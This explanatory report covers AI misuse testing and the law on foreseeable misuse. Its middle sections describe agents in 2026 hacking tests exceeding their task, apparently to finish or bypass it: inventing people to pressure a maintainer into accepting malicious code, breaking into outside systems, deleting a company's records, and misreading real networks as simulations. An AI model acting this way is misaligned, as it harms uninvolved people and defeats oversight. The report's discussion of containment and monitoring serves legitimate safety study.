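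The range has no defenders watching the network and responding to intruders. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end, and a success rate of six in ten would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, the rate would still be about 43%. A score on an undefended network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how alert the victim is.

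A low success rate is also less reassuring in hacking than in a laboratory, because an attacker who fails against one company can easily try the next. James Zhang notes in his taxonomy of threat actors that attackers need only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them. He adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust them fully in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. A model that broke into one company in ten would be very useful to a gang willing to rob any company, but less useful to a state that wanted to get into a particular power station.

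AI agents have also attacked real organisations, in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 and in the break-in at Hugging Face. These cases make it hard to argue that success in a test never carries over to real attacks. But nobody knows how many similar attempts failed, so the cases can't show how often a model that succeeds in six of ten attempts on a test range would succeed against real companies.

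An attacker who gets into a network still has more to do before causing serious damage. A thief has to find something valuable and sell it, and a saboteur has to understand the machinery he wants to break. A cyber range that ends when the attacker takes control of the network doesn't test these later steps.

### Studies that could settle the question

In biology, the most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The trial should also include people with some training in biology. Chan and colleagues want future studies to separately measure how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure. They also want results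 for each type of user, so that nobody has to guess how trained people would perform from a study of beginners.

Participants should also take the written tests, and write a plan before they start the lab work. Researchers could then see whether the people AI helps with the written work are the ones who succeed in the lab. They could also ask experts to predict from each plan whether its author would succeed, and compare the predictions with the results. This comparison would be valuable in the chemical, radiological and nuclear fields, where nobody can safely test a complete attack and evaluators have to rely more on experts' judgement.

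METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. Developers could rely on the exams between trials if laboratory success rose whenever exam scores did, but they would have good reason to give the exams less weight if laboratory success stayed flat while scores climbed. The essay puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of creating a major biology benchmark. Finding people to run a trial is harder than funding it, since the first took four people more than a year. Trials of expert teams working on new designs would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

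This schedule works only if the developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release. The results would come too late for a model with published weights, so its developer would have to wait for a trial or rely on weaker evidence.

To test hacking, researchers could have professional defenders protect a simulated network without telling them when an attack will come, and compare attacks by people using AI, people without it, and AI working alone. They could then repeat the comparison at companies that allow test attacks on their systems, as many already do to find weaknesses. If the models that do best in the simulation also do best against the companies, developers could use simulation scores to predict real intrusions. The companies would need to vary in how well they defend themselves, because researchers would learn little about the badly protected businesses that criminals prefer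 by studying only volunteers with excellent security.

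## Whether misuse tests are themselves dangerous

A written exam about viruses can't make anyone ill. A hacking test is riskier because an AI agent acts on computers, some of which may belong to people uninvolved in the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their tests had targeted outsiders.

### Why realistic tests are risky

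Testers who want to know the most an attacker could get from a model usually switch off its filters, and may give it an attacker's tools, including an internet connection. They may underestimate the model if they skip these steps, but taking them means that a mistake in the test can hurt someone outside it. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, an article in the Spanish-language trade press, makes the same point and adds that the people at risk never agreed to take part in the experiment.

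In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Qinghua Lu (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, explains why agents are harder to test safely than ordinary software. Unlike a conventional program, an agent that fails tries another approach, often many times in one run. The testers have usually told it what to achieve but not how, and if the intended route doesn't work, it may try to use another agent or the real internet.

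### The AISI incident

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two practice networks for hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took what AISI counted as 19 actions on the live internet, some of them against real people.

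In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent other people messages and files, some of which were harmful. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI later notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and the people affected.

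AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented something worse. The maintainer presumably also lost a little time dealing with fictitious people, which nobody had asked the maintainer to accept.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and messages that later agents found and used. Because the runs weren't independent, the share of Mythos 5 runs with such actions, about one in five, is a poor estimate of how often it would take them in a fresh test.

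AISI's own choices also contributed. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although in other runs agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider soon enough. It also had some warning, since it had reported on 21 July that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

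### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, during an internal hacking test that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They were apparently looking for information to help them solve or bypass the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the campaign involved four accounts on four outside services. According to Diario TI, Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

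Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and disclosed three cases on 30 July. Anthropic has since described them in more detail:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
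- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the test, and stopped after concluding that they were real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later extended its search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

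These cases did more damage than AISI's, and SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. It also reports that Irregular, a company that runs such evaluations for AI developers, traced its customers' disclosures to one fault in one scenario. When several developers share a test, a single error can put outsiders at risk each time one of them runs it.

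Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects to treating all the incidents as the same. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out, that Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and that AISI had done so on purpose. He thinks nobody was monitoring any of the tests properly.

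### Evidence of misuse and of misalignment

These tests all began as misuse scenarios. The testers played the attacker and asked an agent to break into a practice target to find out how useful the agent would be to a real attacker. When an agent deceived a programmer or deleted a stranger's records without being asked to, the test also produced evidence of misalignment.

Some people would put less weight on the second kind of evidence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the decisions people made, and is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised. He says developers have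 billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent this and still can't.

Mitchell's explanation accounts for the hacking better than for the choice of victim. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The situation can't be the whole explanation, because the models behaved so differently in the same simulation.

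Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said. It believes their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly. Mitchell still has a point about human decisions, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

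In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it concerns "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This separates misalignment from misuse by whether anyone ordered the action, which works well for AISI's incident but less well when the order is vague. Suppose a thief tells an agent to get a company's customer records by any means, and the agent breaks into the company's supplier. The thief never mentioned the supplier but would probably approve, so the break-in is hard to classify.

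OpenAI plans for both malicious users of GPT-6 Astra and unauthorised actions by the model itself. A filter that detects cyberattacks may help with both, because it can work the same way whether the user or the model started the attack. An investigator has to find out which of them did, because banning the user won't fix the problem if the model started it.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in these incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. If so, an evaluator who tested only the intended use would probably have missed it.

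### A simulation of the same behaviour

AISI has since looked for similar behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. In September 2026 it published results from a simulation in which agents could attack software outside the scope of a security test. One way to do so was a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The model's cyber classifiers were off, and the tests involved no live systems.

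Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. A person might have done the same, so the careless reply may have contributed to some of the attacks. But even when AISI's instructions limited the test to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

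OpenAI reports that, in its own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, because a model can break restrictions less often overall but more often in a particular situation, and AISI chose a situation in which earlier models had caused trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

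The simulation protected outsiders but made the result harder to interpret. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently. Anthropic's reconstruction has the same problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour may not show what they would do on the real internet. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because of the earlier incidents.

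### From the test to the released product

How much we can learn about a product from these results depends on whether they concern an ability or a tendency. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can certainly do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound, but cautions that it isn't clear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

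A tendency to overstep is harder to generalise from. AISI saw only a few events, under very specific conditions and in configurations that weren't on sale, and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. An agent that deceives people when given an almost impossible hacking task may never do so when asked to tidy a spreadsheet.

Anthropic checked whether its current protections would have stopped its three main incidents. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Some newer monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they would have accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

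These are good reasons to think that an ordinary customer wouldn't have triggered the same attacks. They are less reassuring about other kinds of overstepping. A cyber classifier might not detect an agent that makes up a medical diagnosis to complete a purchase, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the study by Sun and colleagues. Filters also miss some attacks. If an agent tried to attack outsiders in 29.2% of comparable runs and a filter stopped 99% of the attempts, about three runs in 1,000 would still end in an attack. The number would be higher if the agent kept trying after being blocked.

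### What evaluators have changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them:

- tighter controls on internet access, which testers now have to justify each time;
- monitoring that watches a test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope;
- a review of how it designs its tests and their environments, including whether agents can solve the tasks in the intended way.

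On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. By then the highest-risk tests had been on hold for roughly two months, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

A later test suggests that the changes were worthwhile and that testers will keep making mistakes. AISI ran its newest cyber range without an internet connection and separately monitored what the models did. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access inside the simulated network than AISI had intended. With a live connection, such an error might have affected someone outside the test.

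Lu's article, from November 2026, starts from the assumption that the inner parts of a test may fail. Testers can relax safeguards inside a sealed environment while keeping other controls around the outside, where the agent can't change them. Lu proposes four patterns for building such an environment:

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverse supervisors | Several people or AI systems assess a proposed action in different ways before the agent may take it | Computing, staff time and slower decisions; all of them may overlook the same danger |
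| Independent verifier | A separate check confirms that a control really works, for instance that a stopped program is no longer running | More tests and review; it confirms only the conditions it checks |
| Silent monitoring | Testers record what the agent does without feeding their findings back to it | Storage and review; the findings don't correct the agent's behaviour |
| Coordinated shutdown | Stopping an agent also stops the work it has delegated, scheduled or left running | Detailed records; without them, a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work |

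AISI's incident shows why silent monitoring would be useful. Testers could have learned from letting an agent plan its deception against simulated people, and still stopped the run as soon as a real person was at risk. Coordinated shutdown would also have to deal with whatever an agent leaves for others to find. Shutdown can't undo changes to another organisation's systems, so the outer boundary still matters most. Lu presents these patterns as designs and doesn't report testing them.

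### Publishing what a test finds

Even a test that touches no outside computer produces information that offenders might want. They could reuse the harmful prompts and use the results to choose which product to try them on.

Evaluators usually deal with this by telling the developer first. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by the Indian Express, describes how AISI's testers got instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. The newspaper agreed not to name that chatbot, but it did name ChatGPT as the one that gave testers hacking tips, perhaps because the possible harm was smaller. AISI shares what it finds with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which US government testers found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent.

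Security researchers do something similar when they give a software maker time to fix a flaw before publishing it. AISI and the NCSC have explored how far that practice suits AI safeguards. It should work fairly well for a filter that the company can update. But waiting won't help if the test reveals a dangerous ability in a model with published weights, so evaluators may need to withhold those details permanently.

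Secrecy can also keep a test accurate, which was part of MLCommons' reason for withholding its altered prompts. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI also withholds a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, which it built with a US government testing centre. It still published the worrying general result that models mostly answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

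Keeping a misuse test secret prevents outsiders from checking it. Anthropic released the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could examine its analysis, although offenders can read it too. Evaluators can probably publish less than that for most purposes. Readers need to know what kind of help the testers sought, how often they got it and under what conditions. Offenders would be more interested in the exact prompts and the steps that worked, so evaluators can show those to the developer and vetted reviewers instead of publishing them.

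Publishing test results also helps people defend themselves. When AISI announced in December that two OpenAI models had compromised its newest cyber range, the NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the results had been kept secret, those organisations would have had no reason to act.

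### The cost of not testing

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that AISI's incident showed why testing was important. He said AISI had caught the behaviour quickly, in versions of the models that the public couldn't use. His argument is incomplete, because the agents would not have targeted those people if AISI hadn't run the test. But Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed how badly misaligned Mythos 5 was. Without realistic tests, Anthropic might have learned this later from a more capable model, perhaps one that someone was using for a real attack.

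Governments can also lose these warnings for reasons unrelated to accidents. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House asked both companies not to share their September models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched the models anyway, so any problems that only AISI would have found were still there at release.

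Evaluators can test for misuse without using the open internet. AISI's newest range was offline, and the models still did well enough to worry the NCSC. Evaluators could therefore start offline and open a connection only if the model fails and the decision to release it depends on that failure. Diario TI's article recommends a similar progression, from simulated networks to authorised targets, with access to outside systems only in exceptional cases and with human approval.

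## Which misuse developers must anticipate under law and standards

A chatbot's developer may have a duty to foresee and test for its use in fraud, even though the user who commits the fraud is to blame. Similarly, the maker of a power saw has to consider that people may remove the guard. Product safety standards have dealt with such cases for decades, and they usually require manufacturers to plan for some misuse but not all. Lawmakers have borrowed much of the standards' wording for AI, although people can misuse a chatbot in far more ways than a saw.

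### Predictable misuse of ordinary products

Much of that wording appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier didn't intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Drafters have to consider such misuse as well as intended use, and apply measures that reduce the risk to a level society will tolerate. For example, the instructions for a bottle of bleach might explain what to do if someone drinks it.

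The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse in ISO/IEC Guide 51 doesn't mention whether the user means harm. A toddler drinking bleach and a man throwing it at someone are both predictable uses that the supplier didn't intend. But the guide singles out vulnerable users, not malicious ones, so it doesn't settle on its own whether a manufacturer has to plan for deliberate attacks.

ISO/IEC also rank the ways of reducing a risk: a safer design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. Guards can fail and people may ignore instructions, so information can't replace the other two. In AI, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is probably the closest thing to a safer design, while refusals and filters are guards and a usage policy that forbids crime is only information. A developer that followed this ranking couldn't rely on its terms of service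 to deal with misuse.

Standards for medical devices are more explicit about intent. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), or IEC 62366-1, covers how to design devices that people can use without dangerous mistakes. IEC counts honest errors as part of "normal use", so a nurse who misreads a confusing display and sets the wrong dose is using the pump normally. Abnormal use is a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer can't reasonably do more to control through the user interface. IEC's examples are reckless use, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. Manufacturers can use the standard's process to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them.

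A deliberate act is therefore not abnormal use if a better interface could reasonably prevent it. By analogy, a developer couldn't dismiss a fraudster's request as abnormal if a simple change to the product would stop him.

A manufacturer may also have to deal with abnormal use under another standard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, explains that ISO 14971, on risk management, covers foreseeable misuse whether or not it is intentional. For example, a patient might deliberately share a lancet, the needle for taking blood samples, with his family even though the instructions say it is for single use. The manufacturer has to consider this misuse because it is foreseeable. Using a disposable scalpel made for general surgery to try experimental brain surgery would be too unusual for the manufacturer to foresee.

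The Johner Institute suggests that once someone has misused a device in a particular way, manufacturers should treat that misuse as foreseeable. This seems workable for lancets, but if a chatbot has millions of users, they have probably misused it in almost every way at least once, so nearly all misuse would count as foreseeable. Developers would then need some other way to decide what to test.

### Why engineers leave attackers to security

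In car safety, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) covers a narrower range of misuse. The standard deals with dangers caused by inadequate design or performance in driving systems, even though nothing has broken. It includes foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", ISO's term for deliberate acts that clearly violate a system's intended use. It would presumably apply to a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be coping, but not to one who tries to make the car hit someone.

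One reason for leaving attackers out is that engineers need different methods to stop them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, so the recipient can tell if noise has corrupted the message. But someone who changes the message on purpose can calculate a new checksum. Detecting this requires cryptography with a secret key.

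Attackers can also invalidate estimates of how often things go wrong. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes a chemical reactor that engineers expect, from experience, to overheat no more than once a year. An intruder could make it overheat every day, or disable the equipment meant to shut it down. The original safety analysis would then be useless. IET's *Cyber Security and Safety*, a code of practice from a professional body for engineers, lists similar difficulties, including that safety analysis is static while cybersecurity is dynamic.

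A safety standard can require engineers to consider attackers even if it leaves the detailed analysis to security. Under IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, engineers have to look for hazards from "malevolent or unauthorised action" if it is reasonably foreseeable. When they find a security threat, they should carry out a separate security analysis. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* criticises the standard for requiring this analysis but no particular protection. The paper lists weaknesses that investigators found at nuclear plants, such as operators charging their phones from USB ports in the control room.

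The split between safety and security works less well for a chatbot than for a reactor. Someone who overheats a reactor has attacked it, but a fraudster who gets a polite email from a chatbot hasn't attacked the chatbot. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) defines safety as typically protecting the outside world from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. Under these definitions, the fraud is a safety problem.

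*AI Safety vs. AI Security* assigns deliberate exploitation to security, but its formal definition of security covers attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, and the fraudster hasn't attacked any of these. If a company's safety team used the second paper's definitions and its security team used the first paper's, each team could conclude that the other was responsible for this fraud.

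### The European rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's definition is similar to Guide 51's. Article 3(13), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. Guide 51 is concerned with injury and with damage to property or the environment, while the Act also covers harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

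Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their risks. As artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the text, a provider must:

- identify the known and foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose;
- evaluate the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after release;
- adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

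Read literally, the last step doesn't cover misuse, so a provider could evaluate the misuse of its system and then do nothing about it. But Recital 65, as the European Commission publishes it, describes a process in which providers also reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Article 14 also supports reading the law as requiring providers to reduce these risks, since human oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or minimise risks under foreseeable misuse too.

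Recital 65 also limits what providers have to do. They should warn customers about foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. They shouldn't have to give the system specific additional training to address that misuse, but they are encouraged to consider it. A provider might therefore comply by restricting access, adding human checks and writing clear warnings, without training the system to refuse anything.

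It is less clear whether foreseeable misuse includes crime. *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, interprets Article 9 as covering use by a malicious actor. This is plausible because the definition depends on whether people's behaviour is foreseeable, not on their intentions. But the courts are unlikely to settle the question until the duty applies. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment.

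### A hiring tool misused and attacked

Suppose a provider sells a tool that ranks job applicants by skills and experience. An employer uses it to guess which applicants have a chronic illness, from clues such as career breaks or voluntary work for a patients' charity. The provider never intended this use, but it is surely foreseeable, because some employers would like to avoid the cost of sick leave. The provider would therefore have to evaluate the risk.

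A tester could write pairs of CVs that differ only in clues about the applicant's health. The tester would check how accurately the tool predicts who is ill, and whether it ranks those people lower even when nobody asks about health. The second check also matters for ordinary use, since an employer with no bad intentions might rely on the rankings.

If an outsider breaks into the tool and makes it produce the same list of applicants who are probably ill, the applicants still lose their privacy, but Article 15 is the more obvious rule to apply. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Security specialists would test this by trying to break in. If they failed, they might correctly report that the tool is secure, even though any customer could still use it to discriminate.

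If the provider removed clues about health from the CVs before the tool read them, neither the employer nor the outsider could get much of a list. But the provider would probably miss some clues, and might remove experience that an applicant wanted the employer to see.

### General-purpose systems

A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its intended purpose, so the developer of a general-purpose chatbot might hope to avoid Article 9 by declaring that the chatbot isn't for hiring or any other high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would make this harder. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the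 advertising suggests otherwise.

So an employer who ranks applicants with such a chatbot may be using it as intended, in the legal sense. The developer therefore has reason to either meet the high-risk requirements or clearly and consistently exclude hiring as a use. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't be binding.

Much of the misuse that worries evaluators also falls outside Article 9. Writing scam emails or malware isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A developer that properly excludes the listed uses has no duty under Article 9 to consider fraudsters, however foreseeable they are.

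The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Under Article 55, their developers have to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025 and don't depend on an intended purpose. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It names four risks that they must assess:

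- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control over the model.

All but the last largely concern misuse. Under the Code, testers should also try to get as much out of a model as realistic misusers could, which is close to what supporters of worst-case testing want. European law therefore requires the most thorough misuse testing for a few very large harms and does much less to make developers test for everyday fraud.

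### American guidance and state laws

US rules also concentrate on severe harms, and the federal ones are voluntary:

| Rule | Misuse covered | What developers do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse, such as for weapons, cyberattacks, deception or sexual abuse images | Follow guidance on assessing and managing the risk | Voluntary; second draft published in January 2025 |
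| White House testing framework | Cyberattacks | Take part in tests before release | Voluntary; completed in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight | Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar catastrophic harms | Publish a similar plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

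NIST, the US standards agency, published its first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and received differing complaints about its scope. The draft covered only deliberate misuse and explicitly left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. CDT, a digital-rights group, and Data & Society, a research institute, thought this too narrow. They pointed out that people can misuse a model to discriminate, for example by having it design a video game that rewards violence against minorities. They worried that developers would conclude from the omission that such misuse mattered less.

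CDT and Data & Society also argued that managing the misuse NIST did include requires considering discrimination. Sexual images made without consent mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. A filter meant to stop these images could harm some of the same people, because automated filters already disproportionately remove images of LGBTQ+ people.

These arguments are convincing for filter design and for deliberate discrimination, which is misuse by any ordinary definition. They are less convincing for hallucination because, although a propagandist can use a plausible falsehood, most hallucinations mislead people who wanted a correct answer. NIST could reasonably leave those errors to a different document, provided someone writes it.

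In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues were more concerned about which models the guidance covered. NIST took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of that size. They thought few, if any, of these posed serious risks, but that cautious companies might follow the guidance for all of them.

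They suggested that NIST give examples of models that its definition clearly included, such as any trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and clearly excluded, such as those that only handle images. They also wanted developers of less capable models to have lighter duties. But they didn't want a completely precise definition, because nobody knows exactly which models are dangerous. A limit based on size or computing power would miss some specialised tools for designing biological molecules, which may still be dangerous.

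NIST paid more attention to marginal risk and to the other companies in the supply chain in its second draft. Days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that the definition came from.

The White House has since concentrated on hacking. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the new framework followed from an executive order of 2 June. The tests measure a model's hacking ability before its wider release, but developers can decline to take part.

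California's SB 53 is binding, but it largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish a plan for assessing such risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a model. A developer could comply by following a weak plan, though outsiders could read and criticise it.

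SB 53 also includes a kind of marginal-risk test. A model's answer doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore use a textbook as its baseline, but not a rival's chatbot. Excluding other models from the baseline partly answers the objection that marginal-risk tests let the total danger grow when each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

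### Who should have the duty

The economics of accident law has long held that a duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. Blaming the offender doesn't settle who should have this duty, because someone willing to break criminal law is unlikely to carry out a risk assessment first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies build products on the same model, and each needs its own filter against requests for malware. At $50,000 each per year, the filters would cost $50 million a year in total. If the developer could build one filter that works equally well for $5 million, the duty should fall on the developer. But if email providers can stop phishing scams for $1 million by improving scanners they already run, they should do it, as people who favour defences outside the model would expect.

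Refusals have costs too, and a developer that looks only at its own budget will miss the ones other people pay. If the $5 million filter also blocked honest security researchers and delayed $60 million worth of their work, the separate filters would be cheaper overall, provided they made fewer such mistakes.

Customers are sometimes in the best position to prevent harm. Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's obligations. This rule seems sensible for an employer who turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, since the developer may never learn about the change. The rule works only for customers whom a regulator can find and who have something to lose.

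The main argument against a broad duty is that "foreseeable" is too vague to guide a developer. After a crime, almost any method looks foreseeable. To protect itself, a developer might document hundreds of unlikely scenarios or make its model refuse anything that sounds risky. The documentation would not prevent misuse, and the refusals would mostly affect honest users.

A precise list avoids this, but it can be too short. A romance scam will never meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people lose their savings, because no single incident is large enough. The Johner Institute warns against confusing misuse that a manufacturer failed to anticipate with misuse that nobody could have foreseen. A developer with a fixed list has less reason to look for foreseeable misuse it has missed.

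Foreseeability may be better for deciding which misuses to consider than which to test thoroughly. Guide 51 treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Suppose a developer can foresee 200 kinds of misuse but can test only 20 in detail. It could roughly estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from all 200, test the 20 with the highest risk, and publish its reasons for leaving out the rest. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann similarly proposes criteria for adjusting the Act's main requirements, based on precaution and on keeping controls proportionate to risk.

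A developer's own records should also affect what it has to anticipate. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks identified through monitoring after release, so a provider that has banned accounts for one kind of misuse can hardly call the next case unforeseeable. But a developer can't rely only on its records, because, as ISO/IEC warn the writers of safety standards, a product with no history of incidents isn't necessarily low-risk.
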